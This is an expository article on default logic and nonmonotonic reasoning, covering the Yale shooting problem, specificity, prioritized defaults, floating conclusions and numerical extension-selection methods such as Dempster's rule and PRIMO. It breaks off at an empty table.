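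### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested default logic on a very short story about change. Any such story raises the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an event leaves unchanged. If John wakes up and then eats breakfast, he is presumably still awake, but in classical logic this follows only with an axiom that eating breakfast leaves him awake. Describing a realistic morning would require an enormous number of these axioms. Defaults seemed to solve this problem by letting one assume that facts persist through events unless something shows otherwise.

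In the story, a person is alive in situation S0. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person, and these three events lead to situations S1, S2 and S3. There are four facts:

1. The person is alive in S0.
2. Loading the gun always makes it loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and the shot is an exception to the persistence of "alive".
4. Whatever is true before an event is true after it, unless the event is an exception for that fact.

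The only default allows us to assume, for any fact f, event e and situation s, that e is not an exception for f in s:

⊤ : ¬exception(f, e, s) / ¬exception(f, e, s)

Working forwards through the story gives the expected result. We assume that loading is not an exception for "alive", so the person is alive in S1, where the gun is loaded. We assume that waiting is not an exception for "alive" or "loaded", so both still hold in S2. Fact 3 then implies that the shot is an exception and that the person is dead in S3.

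Working backwards gives a different result. We first assume that the shot is not an exception for "alive". Then, by fact 3, the gun cannot be loaded in S2. But it was loaded in S1, so by fact 4 the wait must have been an exception for "loaded". We can consistently assume that "alive" persists throughout, so the person survives.

| | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
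| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The one exception | the shot, for "alive" | the wait, for "loaded" |

The two columns describe the only extensions for these three events. Counting exceptions does not help choose between them, because each has exactly one and no consistent account of the story has none. A reasoner who accepts only what both extensions contain concludes that the person is alive until the shot and either alive or dead afterwards.

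In the Nixon example, two rules have opposite conclusions, so the conflict is easy to see. Here a single rule conflicts with itself, because assuming that one event is unexceptional implies that another is an exception. Hanks and McDermott explained that we prefer the first extension because we want to assume persistence from the earliest event to the latest, so that exceptions happen as late as possible. Yoav Shoham called this chronological minimality. Hanks and McDermott acknowledged that it suits this story but not every story. If several years passed before the shot, we might well expect the gun to be unloaded.

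Shoham had built a logic around the temporal criterion, and Vladimir Lifschitz had extended circumscription, a relative of default logic that keeps exceptions to a minimum, so that users could state which exceptions to avoid first. Hanks and McDermott were pessimistic about such systems. They replied that the criterion determines the conclusions, and that people judge the logic by whether it reproduces a preference they already had on other grounds. They also thought that Reiter's rules could not express the preference at all, but this claim turned out to be too strong.

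### Specificity

When the rules describe classes of things, a program can often tell from the rules themselves which conclusion to prefer. Scott Fahlman's NETL, an early system that stored knowledge as a network of classes, chose the conclusion reached by the shortest chain of links. For Tweety the penguin, the chain "Tweety, penguin, doesn't fly" has two links and "Tweety, penguin, bird, flies" has three, so the method gives the right answer. But if someone adds the true but redundant link that Tweety is a bird, a two-link chain also leads to "flies", and the two conclusions tie.

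David Touretzky replaced the length of chains with inferential distance. Penguin counts as nearer to Tweety than bird does because a chain runs from Tweety through penguin to bird. The nearer class's defaults take precedence, and adding redundant links does not change which class is nearer.

Inferential distance applies to networks of classes, but Poole wanted a definition for arbitrary formulas. Poole treated defaults as hypotheses that explain a conclusion. An explanation is a set of defaults, written as ordinary conditionals, that is consistent with the facts and, together with them, implies the conclusion. Poole divided the facts into necessary ones, such as "penguins are birds", and contingent ones, such as "Tweety is a penguin". To compare two explanations, one asks which would still work if the contingent facts were different.

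Let N be the necessary facts, and let D₁ and D₂ be explanations of g₁ and g₂. The first explanation is more general than the second if there is a possible fact P such that

- P, N and D₁ imply g₁,
- P, N and D₂ do not imply g₂, and
- P, N and D₂ do not imply g₁.

The last condition rules out choices of P that yield g₁ without D₁. If one explanation is more general than the other, but not the reverse, the less general one is strictly more specific and is preferred.

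For Tweety, D₁ is "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies" and D₂ is "if Tweety is a penguin, Tweety doesn't fly". Taking P to be "Tweety is a bird" shows that D₁ is more general. Poole considered two candidates for P that might show the reverse. "Tweety is a penguin" fails because it makes Tweety a bird, so D₁ applies too, and "Tweety doesn't fly" fails the third condition. D₂ is therefore preferred to D₁.

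But Poole's list of candidates is incomplete. Let P be "Tweety is a penguin or doesn't fly". With D₂, P implies that Tweety doesn't fly, whichever half is true. With D₁, it implies neither that Tweety flies nor that Tweety doesn't. All three conditions hold, so each explanation is more general than the other and the comparison doesn't favor either. The definition gives the intended answer only if we restrict possible facts, for instance to single literals and conjunctions of them.

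With that restriction, the definition handles many cases well. For example, university students are typically adults, adults are typically employed, and students are typically not employed. The definition favours "not employed" for a student, although the link from student to adult is only a default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this weak specificity and reserves strong specificity for subclasses without exceptions, such as penguins among birds. For Nixon, the definition correctly favours neither extension.

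Combining conclusions causes trouble even with the restriction. Poole gave an abstract example, here filled in with a student, Fred, and an emu, Edna. "Fred has no job" beats "Fred has a job", and "Edna doesn't fly" beats "Edna flies". Yet the conjunction of the two winners does not beat the conjunction of the two losers, as one would expect it to. Let P be "Fred is a student and Edna doesn't fly". The specific rules then imply both winners, while the general rules imply that Fred has a job but do not imply that Edna flies. The specific explanation therefore counts as more general than its rival. The rival also counts as more general than the specific explanation, for the usual reason, so neither wins.

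Specificity is attractive because nobody has to maintain it. Reiter and Criscuolo's repair for the dropout example required rewriting the general rule whenever someone discovered an exception. With Poole's comparison, one adds the rule about the narrower class without changing the others. Loui (1986) likewise aimed to order competing extensions using only knowledge implicit in the rules, in a system that allowed longer chains of defaults. Later work derived specificity from conditional probabilities.

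The strength of a chain can also depend on where its exceptions fall, which comparing classes does not show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Marilyn Ford for this point. If most As are Bs and all Bs are Ds, then most As are Ds. If all As are Cs and most Cs are not Ds, every A may still be a D, because the As may all be among the exceptional Cs. The first chain is therefore stronger, though neither B nor C need be a subclass of the other.

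The Yale story contains no subclasses. The two competing assumptions are instances of one rule and differ only in their fact, event and time, so specificity gives no basis for choosing between them, and someone has to state the preference.

### Stated priorities

Priority and specificity are easy to confuse because they often favour the same rule. Delgrande and Schaub (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in Default Logic*, separate them with two examples. In the first, Canadians normally speak English, Québécois normally speak French, and residents of the north of Québec normally speak Cree. If a northerner does not speak Cree, it is reasonable to guess French, and failing that English. This is priority, since the wider rules are still tried in order when the narrower one fails. In the second example, animals normally walk, birds normally fly, and penguins normally swim. If a penguin is afraid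 of water, nobody concludes that it flies, because under specificity the narrower rule cancels the wider ones even when it fails itself.

Some of the clearest priorities come from law. In Thomas Gordon's example, a creditor holds a ship as security for a debt and wants to know whether the claim is "perfected", or legally effective against other creditors. Possession of the ship is enough under the Uniform Commercial Code, but the Ship Mortgage Act requires the creditor to file a document, and this creditor has not. The Code is newer, and newer laws normally prevail over older ones. But the Act is federal law, and laws of higher authority normally prevail over lower ones. Lawyers settle the conflict between these two principles in favour of authority, so the claim is not perfected. Without this preference for authority, there are four extensions, one for each combination of whether the claim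 is perfected and which statute ranks higher.

In the early 1990s Franz Baader and Bernhard Hollunder, and independently Gerhard Brewka, built priorities into the construction of extensions. In both systems the reasoner starts from the facts and applies a default only when no higher-ranked default is applicable. When the ordering leaves defaults unranked, Baader and Hollunder apply all the highest-ranked applicable defaults at once, whereas Brewka completes the ordering in every possible way and applies one default at a time.

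The two methods can produce different extensions. Suppose the defaults are ⊤ : a / a, ⊤ : b / b, b : c / c and a : ¬c / ¬c, with the third ranked above the fourth. Baader and Hollunder apply the first two together, so b is derived before the fourth default can apply, and the only extension contains c. Brewka also allows an order in which the default for b comes last. The default for ¬c then applies before the prerequisite of the higher-ranked default for c has been derived, which produces a second extension containing ¬c. Applying defaults together also has a drawback. In another of Baader and Hollunder's examples, two low-ranked defaults give a and b, and each conclusion would trigger a higher-ranked default against the other. Unlike Brewka's method, theirs accepts both a and b, and so overrides both of the higher-ranked defaults.

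Delgrande and Schaub left Reiter's definition untouched and translated the priorities into ordinary defaults. They give each default a name n and introduce three new predicates: ok(n) means that it is the default's turn, ap(n) that it has been applied, and bl(n) that it cannot be. A default A : B / C then becomes three:

A ∧ ok(n) : B / C ∧ ap(n)

ok(n) : ¬A / bl(n)

¬B ∧ ok(n) : ⊤ / bl(n)

The second of these covers a missing prerequisite, and the third covers a contradicted justification. Another axiom makes ok(n) true once either ap or bl holds for every higher-ranked default. The translated theory is larger than the original by only a constant factor.

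Suppose "penguins normally don't fly" ranks above "birds normally fly". The penguin rule is considered first and applies, which settles its status and allows the bird rule to be considered. By then ¬flies is known, so the bird rule receives bl. In the other candidate extension, Tweety flies. The penguin rule can't apply there because its justification contradicts the candidate. It can't receive bl either, because its prerequisite is a given fact and "flies" could only come from the bird rule, which can't be considered until the penguin rule is settled. The construction can't continue, so the candidate is not an extension.

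The same translation handles the Yale story. If assumptions about earlier events rank above assumptions about later ones, the only extension left is the one in which the person dies. Reiter's rules can therefore express a chronological preference after all, given some extra vocabulary. This does not answer Hanks and McDermott's deeper complaint, because someone still has to supply the ordering. In the translation, a default can conclude an ordering, as the ship example requires, but the chain of preferences has to end with one that someone asserts.

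### The order puzzle

Three rules are enough to divide these methods. Write A → B for the normal default A : B / B. Suppose A is a fact, and rank the rules from lowest to highest:

A → B, A → ¬C, B → C

In 2007, John Horty interpreted such rules as military orders. A captain orders the heating on in winter. A major orders the window kept shut in winter. A colonel orders the window open whenever the heating is on. It is winter, and a higher officer's order takes precedence over a lower one's. Here A is "it is winter", B is "the heating is on" and C is "the window is open".

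Without priorities there are two extensions. Both have the heating on, because nothing blocks the captain's rule, and they disagree about the window.

A reasoner who always applies the highest-ranked applicable rule cannot start with the colonel's, since the heating is not yet on. The major's rule comes next and keeps the window shut, and then the captain's turns the heating on. The prerequisite of the colonel's rule now holds, but the major's conclusion blocks it. So in Baader and Hollunder's system and in Brewka's early one, the soldier disobeys the most senior officer.

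Brewka and Thomas Eiter thought this plainly wrong and proposed two principles for any account of priorities. First, if two extensions arise from the same defaults except for one default each, the one that uses the lower-ranked of those two defaults should not be a preferred extension. Second, a preferred extension should stay preferred when someone adds a rule whose prerequisite does not hold in it. In the puzzle, both extensions use the captain's rule, but one also uses the major's and the other uses the colonel's, so the window should be open by the first principle.

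The method tests a finished extension. It discards the rules whose prerequisites the extension lacks, drops the prerequisites of the others, and applies the remaining rules in order of rank. Both extensions contain A and B, so all three rules remain, and the colonel's rule now goes first. The result is that the window is open and the heating is on. Only the extension with the open window matches this result and passes.

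| Account | Heating | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Baader and Hollunder; Brewka's early system | on | shut |
| Brewka and Eiter; Horty | on | open |
| Delgrande and Schaub | no extension | no extension |

Delgrande and Schaub's translation requires the status of the colonel's rule to be settled before the captain's, but the colonel's rule depends on the captain's, so the translation gives no answer. They regard the ranking as the mistake. They compare placing B → C above the rule that supplies B to demanding a theorem before its lemma. A user who gets no answer learns that the ordering makes no sense and can correct it.

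This defence is reasonable for someone who writes all the rules and can reorder them, but weak for the three officers, whose ranks do not depend on whose orders trigger whose. The translation also fails on theories without conflict. Given only ⊤ : b / b and b : c / c, with the second ranked higher, it yields no extension, although there is no reason to reject either b or c. Brewka and Eiter's method accepts both.

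Brewka and Eiter's test can in turn be too permissive. Suppose penguins are normally birds, birds normally have wings, winged things normally fly, and penguins normally don't fly. Suppose also that the only stated priority puts the last rule above the rule that birds have wings. Brewka and Eiter accept an extension in which the penguin flies, while Delgrande and Schaub do not. Every extension that survives Delgrande and Schaub's translation also passes Brewka and Eiter's test. The two accounts agree exactly for normal defaults without prerequisites, so their dispute over the puzzle is about rules that trigger other rules.

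Soldiers might prefer a fourth answer, in which they keep the window shut, leave the heating off, and disobey only the captain, who has the lowest rank. No version of default logic considered here allows this, because a default has to apply when nothing contradicts it, and nothing in that set of beliefs contradicts the captain's rule. A person, however, may decline to follow an order because of what obeying it would lead to.

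Not every ordering can be complete. Building on Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman argued in 1991 that a coherent way of combining many criteria of preference needs a "dictator", a criterion that overrides the rest. Lawyers have such a criterion, since a law from a higher authority prevails over a more recent one, but nobody has one for the conflicting defaults about Quakers and Republicans.

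### Believing only what every extension contains

When no ordering is available, a reasoner can refuse to choose and believe only what every extension contains. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, explains why this sceptical policy seems natural by considering the alternatives. One is to pick an extension arbitrarily, as people often do, but then two reasoners with the same information can reach opposite conclusions, and there is no answer to what the information implies. Another is to accept whatever appears in at least one extension, which makes Nixon both a pacifist and not a pacifist. Reading each conclusion as "there is good reason to believe that …" removes the contradiction, but the reasoner still doesn't know what to believe. If an extension exists, the sceptical policy gives a single set of beliefs that is closed under logical consequence and is consistent whenever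 the facts are.

Sceptical consequence in default logic is weak, as the Yale story showed. It also violates cautious monotony, the principle that adding one conclusion to the facts should not remove another. In Makinson's example, with the defaults ⊤ : a / a and (a or b) : ¬a / ¬a, adding the conclusion "a or b" to the facts removes a. Storing conclusions to save time could therefore change a program's answers.

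The converse principle, cut, does hold, so adding a conclusion to the facts never produces further conclusions. If φ belongs to every extension of a theory, each of those extensions remains an extension after φ becomes a fact, because φ was already derivable there. The enlarged theory thus has all the old extensions and possibly some more, so any sentence common to all of them was already common to the old ones. Conclusions can be lost because the extra extensions may not contain them.

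Some logicians have changed the definition of an extension. Witold Łukaszewicz's version keeps a record of the justifications already used, and a default may apply only if its conclusion contradicts neither its own justification nor any on the record. In the earlier example of three neighbours, each comes to the party unless the next one does, and Reiter's logic has no extension. Under the new definition, applying Anna's rule puts "Anna comes and Ben doesn't" on the record. The conclusion of Ben's rule would contradict that, and Anna's presence blocks Carla's rule. Anna alone is therefore a modified extension, and so are Ben alone and Carla alone. The self-defeating default ⊤ : q / ¬q never applies.

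Modified extensions always exist, and adding defaults never removes a credulously supported conclusion, a property called semi-monotonicity. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, use modified extensions in a proof system for norms, where they argue that a sceptical reasoner would discard too many genuine obligations. But the revised definition does not select among extensions, and here it gives three where the original gives none. It also does not restore cautious monotony for sceptical reasoning, because the defaults in Makinson's counterexample are normal, and the two definitions give the same extensions for normal defaults.

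Aldo Antonelli's general extensions (1999) restore cautious monotony. They sort defaults into those that apply, those the reasoner has ruled out, and those that remain undecided. An undecided default contributes no conclusion but can still prevent others from applying. Every theory has a general extension, and sceptical consequence based on general extensions also satisfies cut. In Makinson's example, once "a or b" is a fact, the two defaults conflict and a sceptic should leave a undecided. By cautious monotony, the sceptic then cannot conclude a in the original theory either, even though a is in that theory's only Reiter extension.

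### Do contested arguments still count?

Antonelli's undecided defaults raise a wider question about scepticism. If a reasoner does not accept an argument, can the argument still cast doubt on others? Suppose we add three rules to the Nixon diamond: Republicans are normally football fans, football fans normally support the military, and pacifists normally don't. Does Nixon support the military?

Only the argument from pacifism conflicts with the argument from football, and whether Nixon is a pacifist is already in dispute. Some systems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls ambiguity-blocking, therefore set the pacifism argument aside and conclude that Nixon supports the military. In ambiguity-propagating systems, the disputed pacifism argument still counts against the football argument, so the reasoner draws no conclusion about the military. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta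 argued that even a rejected argument can block a conclusion in this way, and such arguments have become known as zombies.

Reiter's definition with sceptical consequence propagates the ambiguity. It gives three extensions, in which Nixon is not a pacifist and supports the military, is a pacifist and supports it, or is a pacifist and doesn't support it. Because of the third, the sceptic can't conclude that Nixon supports the military. Blocking the ambiguity gives more answers, but its reasons for ignoring pacifism are poor. The sceptic has found only that the evidence is divided, so Nixon may still be a pacifist, and if he is, that counts against the argument from football.

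### Floating conclusions

Conflicting arguments can also support the same conclusion. Matthew Ginsberg gave an example in which Quakers are normally doves and Republicans are normally hawks. Nobody is both a dove and a hawk, but doves and hawks are all political. Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican. In one extension he is a dove and therefore political, and in the other he is a hawk and therefore political. "Nixon is political" is thus a sceptical consequence, though no single argument for it appears in both extensions. Makinson and Schlechta called such a sentence a floating conclusion.

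Ginsberg used the example against a theory by Horty, Richmond Thomason and Touretzky, which accepted only uncontested arguments and so could not conclude that Nixon was political. Makinson and Schlechta generalised the objection to any theory that works from one set of acceptable arguments. Such a theory must miss floating conclusions, so a sceptic should compare the conclusions in each extension and ignore the arguments for them.

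Horty replied with an example in which your parents, who have half a million dollars each, are both about to die. You want to put a large deposit on a yacht, but you will lose the deposit unless you inherit half a million. Your brother writes that he will inherit Father's money and you will inherit Mother's. Your sister writes that she will inherit Mother's money and you will inherit Father's. Both are extremely reliable, but you can't check either letter. Each letter taken alone implies that you will inherit half a million, so this is a floating conclusion. Horty thinks it would still be rash to pay the deposit, because each letter is evidence that the other is wrong, and both may be wrong.

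Prakken (2002) defended floating conclusions in *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning*, arguing that some of the counterexamples depend on an unstated assumption, such as that witnesses who contradict each other lose their credibility. Adding this assumption as a default defeats both arguments, so the floating conclusion no longer follows. The defence is logically sound, but it requires whoever writes the rules to recognise in advance which conflicts destroy credibility.

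Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, looked for a pattern in ten examples. After informally asking people, mostly academics, they judged that one should accept the floating conclusion in four and reject it in six. If Mary's spouse lives in Toronto and her job is in Vancouver, it seems acceptable to conclude that she lives in Toronto or Vancouver. But if Carol's spouse lives in College Park and her job is in Alexandria, both near Washington, it doesn't follow that she lives in one or the other, because she could easily live in between. They propose accepting a floating conclusion by default and rejecting it only if a compromise is possible from which it doesn't follow, or if the conflict discredits the sources generally, as when one witness says that Peter killed the victim with a knife and another says with a gun.

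They disagree with Ginsberg and put the Nixon example among the rejected cases, because a Quaker Republican may well hold moderate views. Their two reasons share the point that the conflicting claims cannot both be true but can both be false, a possibility that no extension represents.

How much it matters that both letters could be wrong depends on how likely that is. In the yacht story, suppose each letter is correct with probability 0.99 and the siblings' errors are independent. The probability that exactly one letter is correct is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, and the probability that neither is correct is 0.0001. Since the letters conflict, they can't both be correct, so the probability that one of them is correct is 0.0198 / 0.0199, or about 99.5%, and paying the deposit looks quite sensible. If there is also a 1% chance that something misled both siblings, such as a confused conversation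 with the family's lawyer, that probability falls to about 66%. Ginsberg's side is right about the first version of the story and Horty about the second, even though the default rules are the same in both.

A sceptical conclusion can even be less probable than one that the sceptic rejects, because both claims may be false. Suppose that someone who is both a Quaker and a Republican is a dove with probability 0.3, a hawk with probability 0.3, and neither with probability 0.4. Suppose also that doves and hawks are political with probability 0.6 and that nobody else is.

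| Statement about Nixon | Extensions that contain it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| political | both | 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| not a dove | the hawk extension only | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |

The sceptic believes "Nixon is political", which is probably false, but not "Nixon is not a dove", which is probably true. Even if every dove and hawk were political, the probability that Nixon is political would rise only to 0.6. The rules may still be right, since most Quakers can be doves and most Republicans hawks even if few Republican Quakers are either. If everyone were either a dove or a hawk, with probability 0.5 each, "political" would have probability 0.6 and "not a dove" 0.5, and the sceptic's choice would be the better one.

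Someone who treats defaults as conventions, like the presumption of innocence, can reply that such a rule was never meant to reflect probabilities, but that reply doesn't work for someone who uses defaults to guess what Nixon is actually like.

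## Choosing the extension with the best numerical score

No agreed ranking exists for the rules about Quakers and Republicans, but someone might be able to estimate how reliable each rule is. In the 1980s, several researchers therefore proposed using logic to generate the consistent sets of conclusions, then using numbers attached to the rules to choose among them.

### Certainty factors and belief intervals

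*Default Reasoning as Likelihood Reasoning* (Rich, 1983) uses certainty factors from Mycin, an early medical expert system. A certainty factor ranges from −1 (known to be false) to 1 (known to be true), and 0 means that the evidence is balanced or absent. Each rule has a factor, and the factor of its conclusion is the rule's factor multiplied by those of its premises. If "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" each have a factor of 0.9, then "Tweety flies" has a factor of 0.81.

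Rich gave the rule that Quakers are pacifists a certainty factor of 0.99 and the rule that Republicans are not pacifists a factor of 0.8. For someone who is both, the program accepts the stronger conclusion and subtracts the weaker factor from the stronger, so it concludes that the person is a pacifist with a factor of 0.19. It reaches the same answer whichever rule it applies first. Certainty factors also solve Fahlman's problem with redundant links, because a link without exceptions has a factor of 1, and multiplying by 1 doesn't change the result.

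Subtraction works badly when one class contains the other. If "birds fly" has 0.9 and "ostriches don't fly" has 1, subtraction leaves a factor of only 0.1 for the conclusion that an ostrich can't fly. So when one rule is a special case of the other, Rich's program accepts the more specific rule's conclusion at full strength. Rich also required the more specific rule to have the higher factor, and pointed out that one can always assign factors this way. But factors assigned to meet this requirement no longer measure reliability. If 99% of birds fly and 90% of emus hop, for example, the requirement rules out using those percentages as the factors.

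Ginsberg (1984), in *Non-Monotonic Reasoning Using Dempster's Rule*, developed Rich's proposal by treating each confidence as a range of acceptable probabilities and combining these ranges with Dempster's rule, a method from statistics. Each piece of evidence divides one unit of belief among the possible answers and may leave part of it uncommitted. To combine two pieces of evidence, the rule multiplies every share of the first by every share of the second, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

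With Rich's figures, being a Quaker assigns 0.99 to "pacifist" and leaves 0.01 uncommitted, while being a Republican assigns 0.8 to "not a pacifist" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The contradictory combination gets 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. The remaining 0.208 consists of 0.198 for "pacifist", 0.008 for "not a pacifist" and 0.002 uncommitted. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the probability that Nixon is a pacifist lies between 0.952 and 0.962. Subtraction gave a barely positive 0.19 from the same two inputs.

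Dempster's rule assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but being a penguin and being a bird are not. Suppose "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" both have strength 0.9. The rule then gives "Tweety flies" a belief of 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47, although knowing that Tweety is a bird adds nothing once we know that Tweety is a penguin. Judea Pearl raised this objection, which *On the Tweety Penguin Triangle Problem* sums up as birdness giving Tweety "extra flying power". The paper replies that the penguin rule should be represented as a belief conditional on being a penguin. *A Model for Non-Monotonic Reasoning Using Dempster's Rule* (Deutsch-McLeish, 1990) notes that Ginsberg had added further rules to detect conditional independence, where one fact makes another irrelevant. With either repair, the conclusion about Tweety no longer depends on the strengths alone.

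### Finding the best explanation first

In *Towards Solving the Multiple Extension Problem*, Neufeld and Poole (1987) separated the logic from the numbers. As in Poole's earlier work, an explanation is a consistent set of hypotheses that implies a goal, but here the hypotheses may be diseases or broken components as well as defaults. Explaining a symptom by malfunctions is diagnosis, while explaining a prediction by defaults is a form of default reasoning, in which each explanation belongs to at least one extension.

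Neufeld and Poole thought that the two uses called for different ways of choosing. Suppose mammals don't fly, bats do, dead bats don't, and Dracula is a dead bat. The explanation on which Dracula flies is wrong, and specificity rules it out. When a machine breaks down, however, every explanation may be possible, and the task is to find the most likely one. They recommended using numbers to make this second kind of choice.

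A valuation function m(g, D) gives a score to the explanation D of the goal g. Neufeld and Poole call the function useful if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives a score to every explanation of every goal.
2. If the facts and D₂ together imply D₁, then D₂ does not score higher than D₁.

By the second condition, adding a hypothesis can never raise a score. Probability satisfies both conditions, and so does a suitable measure of cost.

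A circuit from Poole and Provan (1990), in *What is an Optimal Diagnosis?*, shows how the search works. Four gates, a, b, c and d, are supposed to block a current, but each can short. Current flows if a has shorted, or if b has shorted together with c or d. The gates fail independently, with probabilities of 0.016 for a, 0.1 for b, 0.15 for c and 0.1 for d. An engineer detects a current and wants the most probable explanation. The search runs as follows:

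1. The program can begin by assuming that a has shorted, with probability 0.016, or that b has, with probability 0.1. It puts both partial explanations on hold.
2. It resumes the more probable one, b. This explains the current only with c or d, so it becomes two candidates, "b and c" at 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 and "b and d" at 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
3. The most probable candidate on hold is now a, at 0.016. It already explains the current, so the program reports it and stops.

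The program does not have to finish the other proofs, because further assumptions could only lower their scores. This branch-and-bound search can leave most combinations of faults in a large system unexamined. Before adding a hypothesis, the program checks that the result is consistent with the facts. It recomputes the scores whenever the user reports a new observation. In first-order logic the consistency check may never finish, so the search may not halt. If it does halt, it has found a best explanation or established that there is none.

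The multiplication in step 2 is valid only because the gates fail independently. Neufeld and Poole noted that older medical programs built in many independence assumptions and so lost useful information about exceptions. They proposed making independence a default that the program would give up when it had better statistics. Their prototype handled simple circuits and small medical problems.

### Degrees of certainty in RUM

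At General Electric, Bonissone built RUM (Reasoning with Uncertainty Module), a system that used degrees of certainty from many-valued logic instead of probabilities. *Now that I Have a Good Theory of Uncertainty* (Bonissone, 1989) describes how Pilot's Associate, a US defence research programme, used RUM to help identify enemy aircraft and judge their importance as targets.

RUM gives each statement an interval between 0 and 1. The lower bound measures how far the evidence confirms the statement, and the upper bound measures how far the evidence fails to refute it. A statement with no evidence either way gets the full interval from 0 to 1. A program computes the lower bounds for a statement and its negation separately and reports a conflict if they add up to more than 1.

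To apply a rule with several premises, the program needs a degree for "A and B". It uses a triangular norm, or t-norm, which computes this degree from the degrees of A and B alone. Bonissone and Decker (1986), in *Selecting Uncertainty Calculi and Granularity*, list the conditions that a t-norm T must satisfy:

- T(0, 0) = 0, and T(a, 1) = a.
- Raising either degree never lowers the result.
- The order and grouping of the statements make no difference.

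Many functions satisfy these conditions, and RUM offers five. The table applies them to degrees of 0.8 and 0.9.

| T(a, b) | Result for 0.8 and 0.9 |
|---|---|
| max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.700 |
| (√a + √b − 1)², or 0 if √a + √b < 1 | 0.711 |
| ab | 0.720 |
| 1 / (1/a + 1/b − 1) | 0.735 |
| min(a, b) | 0.800 |

The program uses the same function to reduce a conclusion's degree according to the strength of its rule. The table shows the conclusion's degree when the premise has degree 0.8 and the rule has strength 0.9. When several rules support one conclusion, the program combines their degrees with the corresponding function for "or", S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). If T is the product, two rules that each give a conclusion degree 0.5 together give it 0.75.

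RUM did not allow rules to support each other in a circle. With every t-norm in the table except the minimum, applying such rules repeatedly would keep lowering the degrees until they reached 0. Without circles, RUM could compute all the degrees in time proportional to the size of the rule base. It used attached procedures to fill in a default value when it had too little information about something. It had no rules with "unless", so it could not represent two defaults that block each other.

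### From RUM to PRIMO

RUM's successor, PRIMO (Plausible Reasoning Module), added such rules. Bonissone and colleagues introduced a condition written here as unproved(p, α), where p is a statement and α a threshold. Its value is 1 if the degree of p is below α, and 0 otherwise. They illustrated it with an emu:

bird ∧ unproved(hops, 0.2) → flies, with strength 0.8

emu ∧ unproved(flies, 0.2) → hops, with strength 0.9

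By the first rule, a bird flies unless there is evidence of at least 0.2 that it hops. In Reiter's notation the two rules would be bird : ¬hops / flies and emu : ¬flies / hops. Three more rules have strength 1: emus are birds, flying emus are emus, and flying emus fly. The user enters 1 for "bird", 1 for "emu" and 0 for "flying emu".

The counterpart of an extension is an admissible labelling. This is an assignment of degrees in which every conclusion has exactly the degree that the rules give it. The example has two:

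- "Flies" has degree 0.8. This is above the threshold of 0.2, so it blocks the hopping rule, and "hops" has degree 0.
- "Hops" has degree 0.9, which blocks the flying rule, and "flies" has degree 0.

PRIMO also shares default logic's problem that an extension may not exist. If a loop of rules contains an odd number of "unproved" conditions, as in the example of the three neighbours who avoid one another, there may be no admissible labelling.

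Before choosing between labellings, the program narrows the range of possible degrees for each statement. "Flies" and "hops" both start with the range 0 to 1. To find the highest possible degree of "flies", the program sets "hops" to its lowest possible degree, 0, so the flying rule applies and gives 0.8. To find the lowest, it sets "hops" to its highest possible degree, which blocks the rule and gives 0. So "flies" has the range 0 to 0.8, and by the same reasoning "hops" has the range 0 to 0.9. Another round changes nothing, so the program stops. This step takes polynomial time and never excludes a degree that occurs in an admissible labelling.

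Narrowing the ranges sometimes settles the conflict. If the hopping rule had a strength of only 0.15, "hops" could never reach the threshold of 0.2. The flying rule would then apply in every labelling, and the emu would fly. In the original example, both ranges include 0.2, so the program has to choose.

### The scores for the emu

To score the labellings, PRIMO first takes the midpoint of each undecided statement's range, which is 0.4 for "flies" and 0.45 for "hops". The midpoints for their negations are 0 because no rule supports them. Each labelling assigns 1 or 0 to every statement and the opposite value to its negation. A labelling's score is the sum of the distances between these values and the midpoints, and PRIMO chooses the labelling with the lowest score.

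| Statement | Midpoint | Cost if the emu flies | Cost if the emu hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| flies | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| does not fly | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hops | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| does not hop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.05 | 1.95 |

Hopping costs less, so the program gives "hops" its degree of 0.9 and "flies" a degree of 0.

With more rules, a program needs a systematic way to find the cheapest labelling. Bonissone and colleagues translated the task into weighted satisfiability, in which each clause has a weight and the aim is to find the truth assignment that makes the smallest total weight of clauses false. The emu example becomes six clauses:

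| Clause | Weight |
|---|---|
| flies ∨ hops | infinite |
| ¬flies ∨ ¬hops | infinite |
| flies | 1.4 |
| ¬flies | 0.6 |
| hops | 1.45 |
| ¬hops | 0.55 |

The clauses with infinite weight express the rules, so any assignment with a finite total corresponds to an admissible labelling. The weight of "flies" is the penalty for making it false, which the previous table gives as 0.4 + 1. If the emu flies, the clauses "¬flies" and "hops" are false, and the total is 0.6 + 1.45 = 2.05. If it hops, "flies" and "¬hops" are false, and the total is 1.4 + 0.55 = 1.95. The translation removes the ambiguity, but the problem remains computationally difficult because weighted satisfiability is intractable in general.

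Let f and h be the highest possible degrees of "flies" and "hops". Flying then has a score of 2 + (h − f)/2 and hopping has a score of 2 − (h − f)/2, where lower is better. So in a two-way conflict like this one, the conclusion with the higher possible degree wins.

### Changing the evidence and the strengths

Suppose the user lowers the degree of "emu" to 0.8 but is still certain that the animal is a bird. The flying rule is unaffected, but the highest possible degree of "hops" now depends on the t-norm. The product gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is less than the 0.8 for "flies", so the labelling in which the animal flies is preferred. The minimum gives 0.8, so the two labellings tie.

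| Version | Highest degree of "flies" | Highest degree of "hops" | Cost of flying | Cost of hopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
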